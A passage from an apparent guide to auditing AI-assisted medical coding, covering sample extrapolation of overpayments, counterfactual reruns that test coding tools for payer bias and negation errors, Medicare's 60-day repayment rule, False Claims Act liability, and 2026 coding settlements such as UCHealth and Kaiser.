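If an auditor samples 10 charts from each of 20 days, and results for charts from the same day have a correlation of 0.1, the 200 charts give about as much information as 105 independent ones. CMS lets its contractors sample in batches, but the calculation then has to treat each batch as the sampling unit.

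### From the sample to the sum demanded

The Priority Health audit is a good example of extrapolating from a sample to all the claims behind it, because the Inspector General published enough figures for anyone to check the result. The auditors read 30 cases from each of ten diagnosis groups, whatever the group's size, and the estimate for each group is:

group estimate = net overpayment found × (cases in the group ÷ cases read)

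| Group | Cases in frame | Cases read | Net overpayment found | Group estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 627 | 30 | $43,240 | $903,716 |
| Ovarian cancer | 38 | 30 | $153,899 | $194,939 |
| All ten groups | 2,515 | 300 | $828,010 | $4,751,967 |

The total differs from the official estimate of $4,751,979 by $12, presumably because of rounding. An auditor who ignored the groups and multiplied the sample total by 2,515 ÷ 300 would get $6.9 million, which is more than the $5.9 million that CMS had paid for these diagnoses. That estimate is too high because the sample heavily overrepresents ovarian cancer cases relative to the frame, and each is worth much more than a heart attack case.

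The Inspector General asked for $4,479,698, the lower end of a 90 percent confidence interval, rather than the full estimate of $4,751,979. A limit calculated this way should fall below the true overpayment 95 percent of the time. CMS usually has its contractors use a slightly higher limit, which should fall below the true overpayment 90 percent of the time. Contractors may demand the full estimate if it is precise enough and they have sound statistical reasons.

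For Hospital A's simple random sample, the calculation is:

lower limit = 10,000 × ($52.29 − z × $219 ÷ √200)

Here $219 is the standard deviation of the payment errors in the sample, and z is 1.28 for the contractors' limit or 1.645 for the Inspector General's.

| Basis for the demand | Amount |
|---|---|
| Errors in the sample only | $10,458 |
| Inspector General's usual lower limit | about $268,000 |
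| CMS contractors' usual lower limit | about $324,000 |
| Full estimate | $522,900 |

A small sample therefore costs the payer money. If auditors read 800 charts and found errors at the same rate, the contractors' limit would rise to about $424,000. At $50 a chart, the extra 600 reviews would cost $30,000 and add about $100,000 to the demand. Stratifying the original 200 charts would raise the limit to about $377,000 without any extra reviews.

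States have their own extrapolation methods. Iowa Medicaid's *Extrapolating Error Rate from Statistical Sampling to Larger Populations* (2023) gives an example in which $4,460 of $29,750 in sampled payments was wrong, an error rate of 15 percent. The state subtracts a margin of 4.18 percentage points and applies the remaining 10.82 percent to $1.7 million in claims. It then demands $183,940, compared with $255,000 at the full rate.

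Two CMS rules can change the overpayment estimate a great deal. Contractors must subtract underpayments, which lowers Hospital A's full estimate from $697,200 to $522,900, but reviewers will find underpayments only if they look for missing codes as well as checking whether each billed code has support. Contractors must also count a chart the hospital can't produce as an improper payment. If Hospital A lost two charts for deliveries that were correctly paid at $5,487 each, those two would add $10,974 to the sample's overpayment, more than the other 30 errors combined.

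Under CMS's *Guidance Regarding the Use of Statistical Sampling for Overpayment Estimation* (2019), contractors can extrapolate only if they first have evidence of a sustained or high level of error, such as an error rate of at least 50 percent in an earlier review, or proof that training failed to fix the problem. Hospital A's 15 percent is below that error rate, though a history of similar errors or an Inspector General's audit might justify extrapolation. The guidance sets no minimum sample size but requires a statistician or someone with equivalent expertise to approve the method. The Inspector General says its own audits don't have to establish a high error rate first.

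The Inspector General's auditors mostly select random samples and estimate improper payments with their own free program, described in HHS OIG's *RAT-STATS*. Hospitals don't have to use it, but many do when a settlement or self-disclosure requires a claims review. Priority complained that nobody had shown the program to be accurate. The Inspector General answered that the program's formulas are well known and easy to replicate.

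An estimate applies only to the frame the auditors sampled from, as the Inspector General's statistician confirms in HHS OIG's *Statistical Sampling in OIG Reviews*. Hospital A's $522,900 covers one year of deliveries. Auditors can't apply it to surgical stays, or to the next year if the vendor has updated the tool.

### Changing one thing and running the tool again

An auditor can separate the tool's effect from the coders' by running the tool twice on the same charts and changing one thing between runs. Each chart serves as its own control, so differences between patients don't affect the comparison. The auditor needs a test copy of the software that can't send anything to billing.

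The simplest thing to change in a rerun is the software version. Suppose the old version proposes D62 on 80 of 1,000 charts and the new one on 110. If the new version added the code to 40 charts and dropped it from 10, the coin-toss test applies to those 50. If additions and removals were equally likely, a split of at least 40 to 10 in favor of additions would happen about once in 84,000 tries. The rerun can't show which version was right, so the auditor then reads those 50 charts, and only those. The contract should require the vendor to keep old versions running so that this comparison is possible.

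Language models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so a test that edits a chart to see whether the codes change also needs a baseline. *Compared to What?* (2026) compared changes to a patient's gender with neutral rewording on 919 medical questions. The model's answers changed 14.9 percent of the time with the gender changes and 14.1 percent with the rewording. Without the rewording, ordinary instability would have looked like an effect of gender. For a coding tool, the baseline could be running the same chart again or adding a harmless sentence such as "Patient resting comfortably."

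Testing for payer bias works the same way. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes adding one phrase, such as a statement that the patient has no insurance, while leaving the symptoms, vital signs and examination findings unchanged. An auditor could run each chart with the real payer, then with the payer field blank, and then with a stricter insurer's name. Diagnosis coding guidelines are the same for every payer, so the proposed diagnoses should not change by more than the baseline.

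Price is harder to remove, because it may affect the cutoffs without appearing in the chart. The auditor can ask the vendor to load a payment table in which D62 no longer counts as a complication. If the tool then proposes D62 less often, payment was affecting its suggestions. If nothing changes, the tool may still have learned to favor D62 from years of past claims, which changing the payment table would not reveal.

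In the last test, the auditor takes charts that properly support D62 and replaces every mention of the diagnosis with a sentence that rules it out, such as "Acute blood loss anemia considered and ruled out." If any mention were left, the chart would contradict itself, and the right response would be to ask the doctor. The auditor is checking for what *MamaBench* (2026) calls diagnostic fixation, in which a model gets the original case right and then gives the same answer after a small edit has made it wrong.

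The auditor should also run the reverse test, adding a documented diagnosis to charts that lack one. Suppose the tool adds D62 on 98 of 100 charts after the auditor inserts a sentence confirming the diagnosis, but removes it on only 78 of 100 after the auditor inserts one ruling it out. The 20-point gap measures how much more readily the tool responds to evidence for a code than to evidence against it.

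The wording of the added sentence matters because some phrases can mislead software. *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts* (2022) lists examples, including a test ordered "to rule out" a disease, a "no" that covers only part of a list, and a minus sign after a symptom. The auditor has to decide the correct code for each sentence beforehand, because hospital coding rules treat some uncertain diagnoses as confirmed. People should also check the edited charts. In *DeVisE* (2025), about 5 percent of the vital signs that a language model extracted for the test notes were wrong, and the researchers corrected them by hand.

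### What researchers have tested on coding models

No published study appears to have run the same charts through two versions of a commercial coding tool, or to have tested such a tool with payer or price information removed. The closest work tests whether coding models respond to the right evidence.

*ShifaMind* (2026) describes a model that assigns ICD-10 codes by way of clinical concepts. The researchers masked the concepts most closely linked to a diagnosis and compared the fall in its score with the fall from a control in the same note. The score fell by more than the control in 631 of 917 cases, or 69 percent, which is far beyond chance by the same coin-toss test. The model's training data also relied on a program that looks for words such as "no" or "ruled out" within six words of a concept. An auditor could test a similar tool with "Anemia, which the night team had at first suspected,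 was ruled out", where "ruled out" comes more than six words after "Anemia".

Other systems have also mishandled negation. *NSIDDx* (2026) reports 26 cases in which a diagnostic system counted symptoms the patient had denied as evidence for a disease. In the 2021 study of admission notes, a model read "abstinent from alcohol" as alcohol dependence. Its researchers thought negation did not generally mislead the model, so such mistakes may be rare, but even a rare one matters if it adds a code that pays more.

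*Hybrid-Code v2* comes closest to counting errors by direction. In its small test, GPT-4 without special training wrongly added 7 codes and missed 3, while a rule-based program added 8 and missed 12. Neither split is strong evidence of a lean. If both kinds of error were equally likely, at least 7 of 10 errors would be added codes about 17 percent of the time. An added code also doesn't necessarily raise the payment, and the test did not measure how the errors would affect payment.

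*InsClaimBench* (2026) follows decisions through to payment, though it covers general insurance claims and uses artificial files. It changes facts in a claim and checks whether models change their decisions correctly. The models were more reliable on single rules than on the broader judgments that combine them. An auditor who edits a chart should therefore compare the final payment tier as well as the individual codes.

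## Acting on a finding: repayment, disclosure and enforcement cases

Auditors estimated that Hospital A had been overpaid by $522,900. Federal law sets a deadline for returning overpayments from Medicare or Medicaid, and a hospital that knowingly keeps one can owe several times the amount. Repayment to commercial insurers depends mostly on their contracts with the hospital.

### The 60-day deadline

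The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires hospitals, doctors and Medicare Advantage plans to report and return an overpayment from Medicare or Medicaid within 60 days of identifying it. This applies even if nobody acted dishonestly, whether the cause was a typing error, a faulty rule in a coding tool or anything else.

Under CMS rules, hospitals and doctors have 60 days to report and return a Medicare overpayment. Until the end of 2024, the 60 days began once they had worked out how much they owed, or should have done so. Since January 1, 2025, the period has begun when they know they were overpaid, even if they don't yet know the amount. They can pause it for up to 180 days while they investigate, promptly and in good faith, whether there are related overpayments. The duty covers overpayments received in the previous six years.

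Suppose an auditor confirms on January 5, 2027 that a tool coded an old anemia as current on one Medicare stay. If the hospital looks no further, it has 60 days, until March 6, to repay the overpayment for that stay. If on January 5 it also starts checking other stays for the same error, the 60-day count pauses until the search ends or until July 4, whichever comes first, and repayment for all the affected stays is due about 60 days later. A hospital that waits until late February to start the search has already used most of its 60 days.

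A hospital normally repays ordinary errors through the Medicare contractor that processes its claims. If it suspects it broke the law, it can report itself to the Inspector General, who usually settles such cases for at least one and a half times the overpayment. Hospitals pay more in most cases that begin with a whistleblower.

Ignoring the duty to repay overpayments can be expensive. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's review of recent cases, describes a May settlement in which a psychiatric hospital operator, its founder and two executives agreed to pay $32 million. The government alleged the company had kept Medicare payments that its own consultants had identified as overpayments. The company and the executives also accepted a ten-year exclusion from federal health programs.

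Medicare Advantage plans must look for errors as well as return overpayments. The U.S. Department of Justice notes in its complaint against Kaiser that federal rules require a plan to monitor its own compliance, investigate problems promptly and correct them. In practice, a plan that finds an unsupported diagnosis must delete it from the data it sent to CMS.

### Three ways to know

The False Claims Act penalizes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim to the government, causes someone else to submit one, or avoids repaying money owed. It defines "knowingly" in three ways, none of which requires proof of intent to defraud. The examples below apply these definitions to a hospital whose tool adds the diagnosis code D62 without support.

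| Form of knowledge | Example |
|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The billing director reads an audit that found most of the codes unsupported and keeps billing them |
| Deliberate ignorance | The director cancels the audit because of what it might find |
| Reckless disregard | The rate of D62 triples, coders complain, and nobody opens a chart for two years |

Carelessness alone does not violate the False Claims Act, so a hospital that misses one faulty rule despite sensible checks owes the money back but is not liable under the act.

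In 2023 the Supreme Court decided a case about the drug prices that the supermarket chain SuperValu reported. The defendants argued that they could not have acted knowingly if a reasonable reading of the rules would have allowed their claims. The Court held that knowledge depends on what the defendants believed at the time. A hospital is therefore in a strong position if it billed the arguable low-sodium code from the earlier example in good faith and wrote down its reasons. But if its own staff thought the code was wrong, it can't defend the claim with a reading its lawyers thought of afterward.

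### Damages and penalties in 2026

A defendant who loses owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each violation. The penalty ranges from $14,308 to $28,619, according to the federal table of penalties, eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026). These are still the 2025 figures because a government shutdown prevented the collection of the price data needed to update them, according to a memo from the White House budget office, OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (2026). A notice in the Federal Register (2026) dates the cancellation to April 17. A court can reduce the damages to double the loss, mainly when the defendant reports the violation within 30 days of learning of it and cooperates fully.

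Treble damages on one D62 code worth $581 come to $1,743. With the penalty, the total is between $16,051 and $30,362, or 28 to 52 times what the hospital gained. Using the lower total, the earlier formula for a doubtful code gives an expected loss once the chance of such a judgment exceeds 3.6 percent.

The chance is usually lower than that, because the government has to prove knowledge and most cases settle for much less. Hospital A overbilled about 1,200 deliveries by a total of $697,200. If all of them were knowing false claims for federal money, the statutory minimum would be about $19.3 million, while a settlement at twice the loss would be about $1.4 million.

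### When software helps a defense, and when it hurts

A hospital can argue that it bought a reputable product, that certified coders approved every code and that it had no reason to suspect an error. This is a good defense if the records support it. The most useful records would show that the hospital tested the tool for both overcoding and undercoding before going live, investigated when the billing rate for a code jumped, and repaid any overpayments it found.

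The same records can defeat the defense. If a log shows coders accepting suggestions after nine seconds, that suggests nobody was checking them, and a lower cutoff for D62 alone suggests that someone wanted more of that code. Repeated errors from one program are hard to dismiss as isolated. If even one coder has complained about the rule, the hospital has to explain why it kept the rule in place.

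Managers who skip an audit to avoid learning about overpayments aren't safer, because the False Claims Act's definition of knowledge includes deliberate ignorance. Lawyers often direct an audit so that their advice about it stays confidential, but the provider must still repay any overpayments.

A hospital that buys its coding tool from a vendor remains liable because it submits the claims. The vendor may also be liable for causing false claims. Gibson Dunn reports a $56.5 million settlement in June 2026 with a health services company, a mobile assessment business it had bought and that business's founder. They assessed patients and reported diagnoses to Medicare Advantage plans, and the government alleged that they had caused the plans to submit false codes. The government would find it harder to make this case against a software vendor, which is further from the claim than a company that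 examines patients. It would be easier if the vendor had set the tool's cutoffs and took a share of the revenue.

### UCHealth's rule about vital signs

Hospitals bill for the resources they use in an emergency visit at one of five levels, separately from the doctor's fee. CMS lets each hospital write its own guidelines for choosing the level, provided they reasonably reflect the resources used. According to the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with UCHealth, a Colorado hospital system, ten UCHealth hospitals had software that applied one such guideline from November 2017 to March 2021. The software billed the top level, CPT 99285, if staff had checked a patient's vital signs more times than the number of hours the patient was there, except for stays shorter than an hour.

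The rule is much looser than it sounds. Suppose a nurse checks a patient with a sprained ankle on arrival and every hour after that, and the patient leaves after two and a half hours. That is three checks in 2.5 hours, so the visit is billed at the top level. Any patient checked on this schedule will meet the test, however long the stay, because the check on arrival makes the number of checks exceed the number of hours. The rule could only raise a bill or leave it unchanged.

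A highlight would not have helped a reviewer here, because the vital signs were in the chart and the highlight would have marked them accurately. The error was treating them as proof of a severe case, which a reviewer could discover only by checking what the top billing level requires.

The government alleged that UCHealth knew the rule did not meet the billing requirements. Its coding employees complained repeatedly. Patients complained too, and UCHealth responded to them individually without changing the rule. CMS also sent repeated reports identifying UCHealth as a "High Outlier" for its use of the top code. An outlier report doesn't prove that any bill is wrong, but combined with complaints from coders, it is a strong reason to review some charts.

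UCHealth agreed in November 2024 to pay $23 million, twice the $11.5 million counted as restitution, and did not admit liability. Timothy Sanders, the whistleblower who sued in 2021, received $3.91 million, or 17 percent. The agreement doesn't protect individuals from liability or anyone from criminal charges, and UCHealth can't pass the cost of the investigation on to Medicare. UCHealth's coding rule compared two numbers and used no machine learning. In the Department of Justice's *UCHealth Agrees to Pay $23M to Resolve Allegations of Fraudulent Billing*, Colorado's acting U.S. attorney promised to pursue companies that "adopt automatic coding practices that lead to unnecessary and improper billing".

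### What Kaiser's doctors saw

Kaiser Permanente runs Medicare Advantage plans and works with its own medical groups. Kaiser affiliates agreed in January 2026 to pay $556 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. The government alleged that from 2009 to 2018 Kaiser searched patients' records for diagnoses that would raise its payments and pressed doctors to add them to the notes of past visits. No court has decided whether the allegations are true, and the account that follows is the government's.

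In its amended complaint of December 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice estimates that there were roughly half a million added diagnoses and around $1 billion in payments for them. The diagnoses came from three kinds of search. Algorithms searched records for key words, test results and drugs that might point to an undiagnosed condition, and Kaiser later added language-processing software that could read the notes. A program called "refresh" listed old diagnoses not yet recorded that year, and in Colorado, physicians read the charts.

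The complaint reproduces many of the resulting messages, making it the fullest public record of how a disputed coding program presented evidence to doctors. A 2012 message told a doctor that a chest x-ray from the day of the visit showed her patient had atherosclerosis of the aorta, a hardening of the body's main artery, and asked her to add the diagnosis, which she did. A 2013 message asked for an addition to a January visit note, citing an imaging report from the previous October. A doctor who disagreed had to give a reason, which would go to another physician.

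The Colorado messages looked most like a modern coding screen, with a suspected diagnosis and a line of "supporting data" quoted from the chart. The note from one patient's physical examination in October 2013 did not mention emphysema, a lung disease. Six days later, the doctor received a message proposing emphysema and quoting a 2008 scan: "There is minimal emphysema." She copied the quotation into the record the same day. CMS paid the plan $2,813.76 for the diagnosis, which Kaiser deleted in 2015.

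The quotation was presumably accurate, but of the four questions for checking a code, it helped answer only whether the patient had the disease. The code failed because the disease had played no part in the visit, and the doctor would have had to reread her own note to see that.

Colorado's reviewers sent 10,900 such messages in 2014, which led to 9,432 additions, an acceptance rate of about 87 percent. Kaiser later deleted every diagnosis from the Colorado program, more than 10,000 in all. This result is striking because the quoted evidence was meant to let doctors make up their own minds, but the quotations were not the only cause. Managers followed up with doctors who left messages unanswered or rejected too many, the medical group paid doctors to respond, and the physician in charge advised them to spend no more than a minute on each message.

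The messages often left out evidence against the diagnosis. Colorado auditors sent doctors a query that proposed obesity hypoventilation syndrome, a breathing disorder of obese people, for patients on oxygen. One doctor added it for an underweight woman who was five feet nine inches tall and weighed 108 pounds, a body mass index of about 16. Elsewhere, a physician assistant who had seen an obese patient about knee pain added malnutrition after a prompt from Kaiser. Kaiser did not tell the physician assistant that the patient's primary care doctor had received the same prompt and had recorded that the patient was not malnourished.

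Kaiser is also alleged to have created some of the evidence that its software later found. In Northern California, managers told radiologists to describe any calcium in the aorta as atherosclerosis, whether or not it mattered. Software searched the reports for that term, and other doctors then received requests to add the diagnosis. They added it 67 times in 2010 and about 10,500 times in 2012. Some doctors had objected that the diagnosis would automatically enroll patients in a heart disease prevention program and create more follow-up work. Kaiser dropped the automatic enrollment, which allowed diagnoses to rise without the follow-up care.

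This case shows the discordance pattern from the claims screens, and the reason for it is on record. By 2018, Kaiser's doctors had given the diagnosis to more than 40 percent of its Medicare Advantage patients in California, up from about 2 percent before the campaign, when Kaiser's rate roughly matched traditional Medicare's. One doctor wrote that the condition was nearly universal at that age and clinically unimportant in almost all cases.

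Although large, the settlement may not have exceeded the gain. An internal audit in 2016 found errors in about 60 percent of the added diagnoses it examined. If that rate applied to the whole $1 billion, the overpayment alone would be about $600 million. This calculation is rough because the audit targeted one region's additions. The government may have accepted less because it could have lost at trial. Two former employees who were whistleblowers will share $95 million.

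### Other cases in 2026

Most of the year's other coding settlements also concern Medicare Advantage. Aetna agreed in March to pay $117.7 million. Gibson Dunn, which describes the case without naming the insurer, says the company searched medical records for diagnoses to add but did not withdraw earlier ones that the same reviews showed to be unsupported. In a later period, it allegedly submitted or failed to delete morbid obesity codes for patients whose recorded body mass index didn't support the diagnosis. A short program comparing the codes with the recorded index would have found those cases.

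Three settlements in August included those with Complete Health, a primary care company, and Monogram Health, a medical provider. Complete Health agreed to pay $14.1 million after allegedly submitting false codes for three years (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Complete Health to pay $14M to settle Medicare Advantage fraud allegations*; Law360, *Health Provider To Pay $14.1M To Settle False Diagnoses Suit*). Monogram Health agreed to pay $2.4 million to settle allegations that it caused plans to submit false codes (Department of Justice, 2026, *Medicare Advantage Provider Monogram Health Agrees to Pay $2.4M*).

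The Villages Health, a Florida medical group, agreed to a far larger settlement of $541.5 million over codes from 2020 to 2024. Humana bought the group in 2025, according to Pifer Parduhn (2026), *Humana-owned Villages Health agrees to $542M settlement for overbilling Medicare*. The Villages Health had reported the conduct itself, according to Law360's *Bankrupt Villages Health System Agrees To $541.5M FCA Deal*. A provider that discloses an overpayment can therefore still owe a large sum. Because the company is bankrupt, the government may collect less than the agreed amount.

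In the most recent settlement, a nonprofit that ran health plans for people with HIV agreed to pay $1.44 million over allegations that it submitted false or invalid codes or failed to delete them (Department of Justice, *AIDS Healthcare Foundation Agrees to Pay $1.44M*, 2026).

| Month in 2026 | Who agreed to pay | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| January | Kaiser affiliates | $556 million |
| March | Aetna | $117.7 million |
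| June | Health assessment companies and a founder | $56.5 million |
| August | Complete Health | $14.1 million |
| August | Monogram Health | $2.4 million |
| August | The Villages Health | $541.5 million |
| October | AIDS Healthcare Foundation | $1.44 million |

These add up to about $1.29 billion. All seven settled allegations, and none of the sums measures how much false coding goes on.

States have false claims laws of their own. Massachusetts has brought a case against UnitedHealthcare, and Gibson Dunn reports that several other states took steps in 2026 to widen their laws.

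None of the health care settlements that Gibson Dunn lists for the first half of 2026 involves an allegation that an AI coding tool was itself the fraud. The Kaiser case comes closest because it involved language-processing software, but the government's theory would have been the same if people had done all the searching, as they did in Colorado. How a court would treat a hospital that relied in good faith on a language model remains untested.

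### Federal audits and the 2023 rule

Most plans will face an audit long before any prosecution. CMS said in May 2025 that it would audit all of the roughly 550 eligible Medicare Advantage contracts every year, up from about 60, and increase its staff of coders from 40 to about 2,000. It also planned to check up to 200 records per plan, depending on the plan's size.

How much the audits can recover depends largely on the 2023 rule that let CMS extrapolate. A Texas court struck the rule down because CMS had changed its reasoning between the proposed and final versions without giving the public a proper chance to comment. The change concerned an allowance, which CMS had once promised and then dropped, for errors in traditional Medicare's own data. The court did not decide whether extrapolation is fair.

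Insurers argue that without the allowance, audits would leave plans underpaid. Suppose a disease costs $4,000 a year to treat, but one in five of traditional Medicare's codes for it is wrong and was assigned to a patient who costs nothing extra. CMS then calculates an average cost of $3,200 per code and pays plans that amount. A plan that submits 100 codes with the same error rate receives $320,000, which is exactly what its 80 sick members cost. If auditors remove the 20 wrong codes, the plan receives $256,000, which is $64,000 less than those members cost.

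The arithmetic is right, but it covers only one kind of error. Traditional Medicare also leaves many real diagnoses unrecorded, which makes the payment per code too high. CMS's study, published with the proposed rule, found that errors in the data did not bias payments against plans, but insurers disputed its methods. The principle behind the allowance is therefore sound, but its size is uncertain.

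While the Texas decision stands, CMS cannot use the rule it was relying on, but it can still audit plans and recover money for the members it samples. The Inspector General's extrapolated estimates, such as the one for Priority Health, are recommendations and take effect only if CMS acts on them.

### How the government picks its targets

The government increasingly uses software to decide whom to investigate. In June 2025, the Justice Department announced a Health Care Fraud Data Fusion Center, which combines several agencies' data and uses AI to look for suspicious billing. CMS said in its audit announcement that software would also help its coders flag unsupported diagnoses.

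Private parties also mine billing data for cases. Gibson Dunn reports that the department formalized its encouragement of whistleblowers who do this, and that people had filed more than 780 whistleblower suits in fiscal 2026 by April. A data miner can see that a hospital's D62 rate has tripled without any inside knowledge. The hospital should assume that someone outside will check its rate over time, and should check it before they do.

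These screens have the weaknesses of any claims analysis, and they can't show what anyone knew. The evidence of knowledge in the Kaiser case came from internal emails, training slides and audit reports.

### What the cases turned on

In the larger cases, the government relied mainly on what managers did after they learned of a problem. Kaiser's compliance staff raised concerns about Northern California's late additions in a review of 2012 records. A larger 2015 audit of more than 27,000 additions found errors in about 75 percent, and the 2016 audit followed. Another internal check found that when doctors added cachexia, a severe wasting condition, in response to a prompt, the documentation was missing or contradicted the definition more than 90 percent of the time. According to the government, Kaiser left the algorithm behind those prompts unchanged for several years.

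A search only for diagnoses that raise payment is damaging evidence because it is hard to explain as an effort to improve patients' records. Kaiser's algorithms ran on Medicare Advantage patients and skipped the traditional Medicare patients its doctors also treated. When two auditors discussed searching for a condition linked to a deadly cancer, a manager replied that the strategy covered only conditions in the payment models. Colorado's reviewers were told not to report a new diagnosis if the patient already had one in the same payment category.

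Northern California's medical group pressed its doctors to meet a target of renewing 99 percent of the old diagnoses on their lists, and reached 99.2 percent in 2012. Some patients recover, so a rate that high suggests that doctors were confirming the lists without checking them. Doctors could accept a proposed diagnosis with no further work, but had to justify a refusal in writing, sometimes to several reviewers. An auditor can look for the same imbalance in any coding tool by counting the clicks and approvals needed to accept a code and to reject one.

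The type of software mattered much less. UCHealth used a fixed rule and Kaiser used algorithms and human readers, but the government made a similar argument in both cases.

The government alleges that Kaiser withdrew the diagnoses its compliance office's annual audits had marked as wrong, but left thousands of similar ones in place and submitted more the next year. An auditor who finds a bad code should record its cause, list every other claim the same cause could have affected, and name the person who must check them before the 60-day repayment deadline.
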